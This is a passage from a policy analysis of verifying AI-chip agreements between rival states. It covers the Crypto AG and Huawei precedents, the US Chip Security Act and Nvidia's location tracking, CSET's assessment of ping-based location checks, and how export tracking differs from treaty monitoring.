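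**A third state** that makes neither side's equipment may suspect both. For that state, neither a clean report nor an alarm is as convincing as it would be from a sound monitor (the last row of the table of alarms). It could keep copies of the hashes, host a laboratory or, if it can get chips from outside both blocs, operate its own examining machine. It may also be a prover, since Daley expects a real agreement to need cooperation from other states that host AI chips.

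Third states affect deterrence even if they inspect nothing, because the penalty for cheating depends partly on how many of them help impose it. Suppose that China would lose its gain from cheating if caught, that American sanctions alone would cost it as much as that gain, and that sanctions by other states would double the cost. Persuading those states to impose sanctions would then reduce the detection rate needed to deter cheating from just over 50 per cent to just over 33 per cent.

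## How have states reacted to dependence on a rival's equipment?

A state that depends on a rival's equipment can keep buying it, inspect it or find another supplier. Governments have tried all three with cipher machines, mobile networks and, since 2025, AI chips.

### Crypto AG: proven interference

For decades, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. Their evidence included internal histories from the intelligence services.

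Crypto AG sold secure cipher machines to friendly governments and machines with weakened ciphers to others. The weakened machines did not need a hidden transmitter, because American codebreakers could read messages they had intercepted by ordinary means. More than 120 countries bought from the company. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, gave up its stake in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

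Suspicion did little damage to sales. Argentina began to distrust its machines after the Falklands War of 1982, but it accepted an assurance that only an older voice scrambler was weak and kept buying. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, held him for nine months, and then resumed its purchases. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines.

A control table would have listed Crypto AG under Swiss law, with no link to the United States or West Germany, which secretly controlled it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about this control since 1993. Treaty members that rely on a neutral supplier or laboratory therefore need to know who owns it and who could pressure it, as well as where it is registered.

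### Huawei: exclusion on suspicion

No Western government has published comparable proof against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment and AI chips, but many have excluded it from their mobile networks. Australia did so in 2018 because it thought some suppliers would likely have to follow a foreign government's orders. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

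The most specific public allegation comes from Bloomberg, which reported in 2021 that Australian officials had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012. The code reportedly copied data to China and then deleted itself. Huawei denied this, and no government has published the evidence.

Britain first tried inspection: from 2010, a centre funded by Huawei and supervised by British officials examined the company's equipment and source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects and said it could give only limited assurance. British cybersecurity officials attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. The inspectors had also struggled to confirm that the source code they read matched the software running in British networks.

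In July 2020 Britain banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was a change in US sanctions that forced Huawei to find new chip suppliers, which British officials did not think they could vet. Ten years of inspection had found no sabotage, but the inspectors' knowledge lost much of its value once the supply chain changed.

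China has also excluded suppliers without publishing proof. In 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, after a security review whose technical findings it did not publish. Governments have some reason not to wait for proof, since a later update can compromise equipment that was harmless when it was bought. But governments can also use this argument to protect their own industries, and outsiders often can't tell which motive is behind a ban.

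### The dispute over AI chips

On 15 May 2025, eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from taking restricted AI chips to China. The bill would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month.

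China reacted while the bill was still a proposal. On 31 July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. It also claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator demanded documents but presented no evidence of a backdoor.

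Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor. On 5 August, its security chief published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", arguing that any such feature would also give hackers a way in. The same day, a senior US official said the government was discussing software or physical changes to track chips better, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

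A week later, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China (Crouse 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The report supports China's fear of covert tracking but not its claim about the H20, because the authorities added the trackers to particular shipments and nothing in the report suggests that Nvidia built them into its chips.

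In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could help prevent smuggling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

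In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical check such as a periodic audit. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and objects that audits at predictable times would let a cheater move the chips beforehand.

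According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a draft of the bill prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process". A Chinese owner might not be reassured, because the process would presumably be American.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill that month, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that working prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100. Trade associations had also demanded validation at global scale before the law takes effect. The fund objected that nobody can test the technology at that scale without deploying it.

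Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's views in November. He said the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster's recollection is plausible, though, because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

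Nvidia's public position then changed quickly. By the end of November, it was requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to prove their chips' locations with Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 3 December, its chief executive told a Senate committee that Nvidia had deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and was committed to sharing information with the US government (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

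None of this contradicts Nvidia's 2025 denial, because software that a customer knowingly installs is not a backdoor. But a Chinese official could fairly conclude that it had been reasonable to ask about tracking. There is still no public evidence that Nvidia could shut down an H20 remotely.

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The bill includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three export measures in the bill. The Republican chairman of the Senate Banking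 Committee had endorsed the chip measures on 3 December.

### What location checks can do

In September 2026, three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most detailed public assessment of these checks. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explains the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026). The researchers cite an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because it depends on guessing how much smuggling went undetected.

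CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

| Method | How it works | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Not secure enough |
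| Inventory software | A program keeps a list of the owner's chips | Not secure enough |
| Satellite positioning | The chip's location comes from GPS signals | Not secure enough |
| Network topology | The chip's network connections suggest where it is | Not secure enough |
| Ping-based check | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Meets all four criteria |

Security is hard, for example, because video can be faked. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that a smuggler could stage a video walk-through or generate one with AI.

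A ping-based check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Suppose an exporter has approved a chip for use in Malaysia, and a trusted server in Singapore sends it a signal. At the speed of light in fibre, a signed reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

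The check has several weaknesses. It works poorly near borders. Shenzhen is about 30 kilometres from central Hong Kong, which adds only 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary network delays often vary by more than that. A thief who extracted a chip's key could answer from the approved site while the chip ran elsewhere, which is why Tee and Happel want to use physical fingerprints instead of keys. An offline chip can't answer at all. A correct answer also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting time on it.

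CSET compared the costs of the two acceptable methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is hard to dismiss because it held in every scenario. CSET recommends a ping-based system with a small number of inspections, which could follow up when a chip doesn't respond to a ping.

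IAPS's earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At about $30,000 each, 450,000 smuggled chips would be worth $13.5 billion. Even at a hundred times the estimate, the system would cost less than 1% of that, so its cost would hardly be a reason not to build it.

Companies would run most of the checks. CSET recommends that the Commerce Department initially let exporters use any method that meets the four criteria. In a ping-based system, the chip's designer would probably supply the keys and software, a party the department trusts would run the servers, and the department would investigate suspicious results. All of them could easily belong to the American bloc, leaving China with no part in producing or checking the evidence.

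### Imposed tracking and agreed monitoring

A treaty could use much of the same technology, but the owner of the chips would have a very different position.

| | Tracking by an exporter | Monitoring under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The exporter's government | Both governments |
| Who receives the results | The exporter and its government | Both sides, within agreed limits |
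| What the owner gets in return | Permission to buy chips | Evidence about the other side |
| How the owner can dispute a result | By appealing to the exporter's government | With its own copy of the evidence |
| Who can add functions later | The exporter and its government | Both sides together |

Tracking can serve a chip's owner rather than a foreign government. Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres for security, according to Reuters. Because Google controls the tracking system, it has no reason to fear it.

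Tracking by an exporter could make a treaty harder to negotiate because the tracking and the treaty's verification may depend on the same keys and firmware. If American companies and officials have used chips' replies for years to enforce export controls, China will probably see a proposal for American remote attestation as an extension of those controls. The H20 dispute supports this prediction, since the Chinese regulator cited American tracking proposals before any had become law. But this is only one case, and China also had a commercial reason to turn buyers away from Nvidia.

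China also has reason to expect that tracking chips will lead to controlling them. The 2024 IAPS study of location verification said that regulators might later use remote commands to lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would stop advanced chips from connecting without a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences would then have the power over foreign data centres that China said in 2025 it feared.

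Tracking by an exporter could still help an agreement. It would test ping-based checks on far more chips than any laboratory could, and it would produce a partial register of where American chips are, which a verifier looking for undeclared data centres would want. But the register would omit Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust the American companies that compiled it.

The parties to a treaty could limit the damage by keeping treaty monitoring separate from export-control enforcement. Monitors could use their own hardware and keys, and the agreement could forbid either government from using the findings to enforce export controls. This separation is easier with devices outside the AI chips, such as network taps, than with features built into the chips.

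### China's purchases and Huawei's output

Since the H20 dispute, China has restricted purchases of American chips without ending them. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. In January 2026, China let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

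According to Reuters, as cited in Crawford's *Where Are the Chips Now?* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland by late November 2026. China had approved some imports but not large-scale ones. Several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. A government convinced that the chips contained an American off switch would be unlikely to let its biggest companies install thousands of them. China seems more likely to be trying to limit its dependence while its own industry catches up.

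Huawei is central to that attempt, but outsiders know little about how many chips it makes. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. If Huawei met that target, there would be as many H200s waiting in Hong Kong as 910Cs made that year, and each H200 is more powerful than a 910C. China would give up a lot of computing power by refusing them.

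Nvidia describes China as less dependent. In October 2026 it dismissed smuggling as insignificant beside "the ocean of domestic compute China already has", according to Bot Mutiny. But Nvidia wants permission to sell to China, and this argument makes its exports look harmless.

CSET found from 2025 data that Chinese toolmakers were steadily gaining market share in several kinds of chip fabrication equipment but remained weak in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. China lost share in all the main categories of equipment for assembly, testing and packaging. The US defence bill would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking tools to China. That may slow Chinese factories for some years, but it also gives China a stronger reason to develop replacements.

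### Is time running out for hardware governance?

Ansari argues that states can build governance features into AI chips only while a few companies make the chips, and that this period is ending. Ansari allows five and a half to eight years for developing and deploying such features, so work that began in April 2026, when the paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

Evidence from late 2026 supports the direction of this claim but not a specific date. Chinese companies are replacing some foreign tools, and the government is steering buyers towards domestic chips. But Taiwan still makes most leading-edge processors, and China's weakness in lithography could keep production concentrated for years.

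Politics may end the supply of American chips to Chinese data centres much sooner than technology does. Shepardson and Freifeld cite a former White House official who says the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. China is also holding back large imports of the older H200. If both policies continue, a monitoring feature that Nvidia began designing today might never reach many Chinese data centres.

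Ansari's argument applies mainly to features inside the chip. A tap or gateway at the boundary of a data centre can hash traffic from Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Such monitoring depends on an agreement between the governments, whoever makes the chips.

Separate supply chains could make verification easier. In Cankaya's low-trust design, each side needs chips it trusts for its own examining machine, and China would have none if it bought all its chips from American suppliers. A Chinese chip industry could supply an independent machine to check the American one, and it would not need the most advanced factories to make the machine's simple controller.

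This benefit depends on how separate the supply chains are. In 2025 the analysis company TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. A Chinese examining machine built from such chips would share suppliers with an American one.

Separate supply chains also make it harder to count chips. Tracking every chip from the factory is easiest when most come from one company's factories in Taiwan. If China makes more of its own, the United States will need access to Chinese production records and factories to know how many chips exist, and China will want the same access to the factories that supply American companies.
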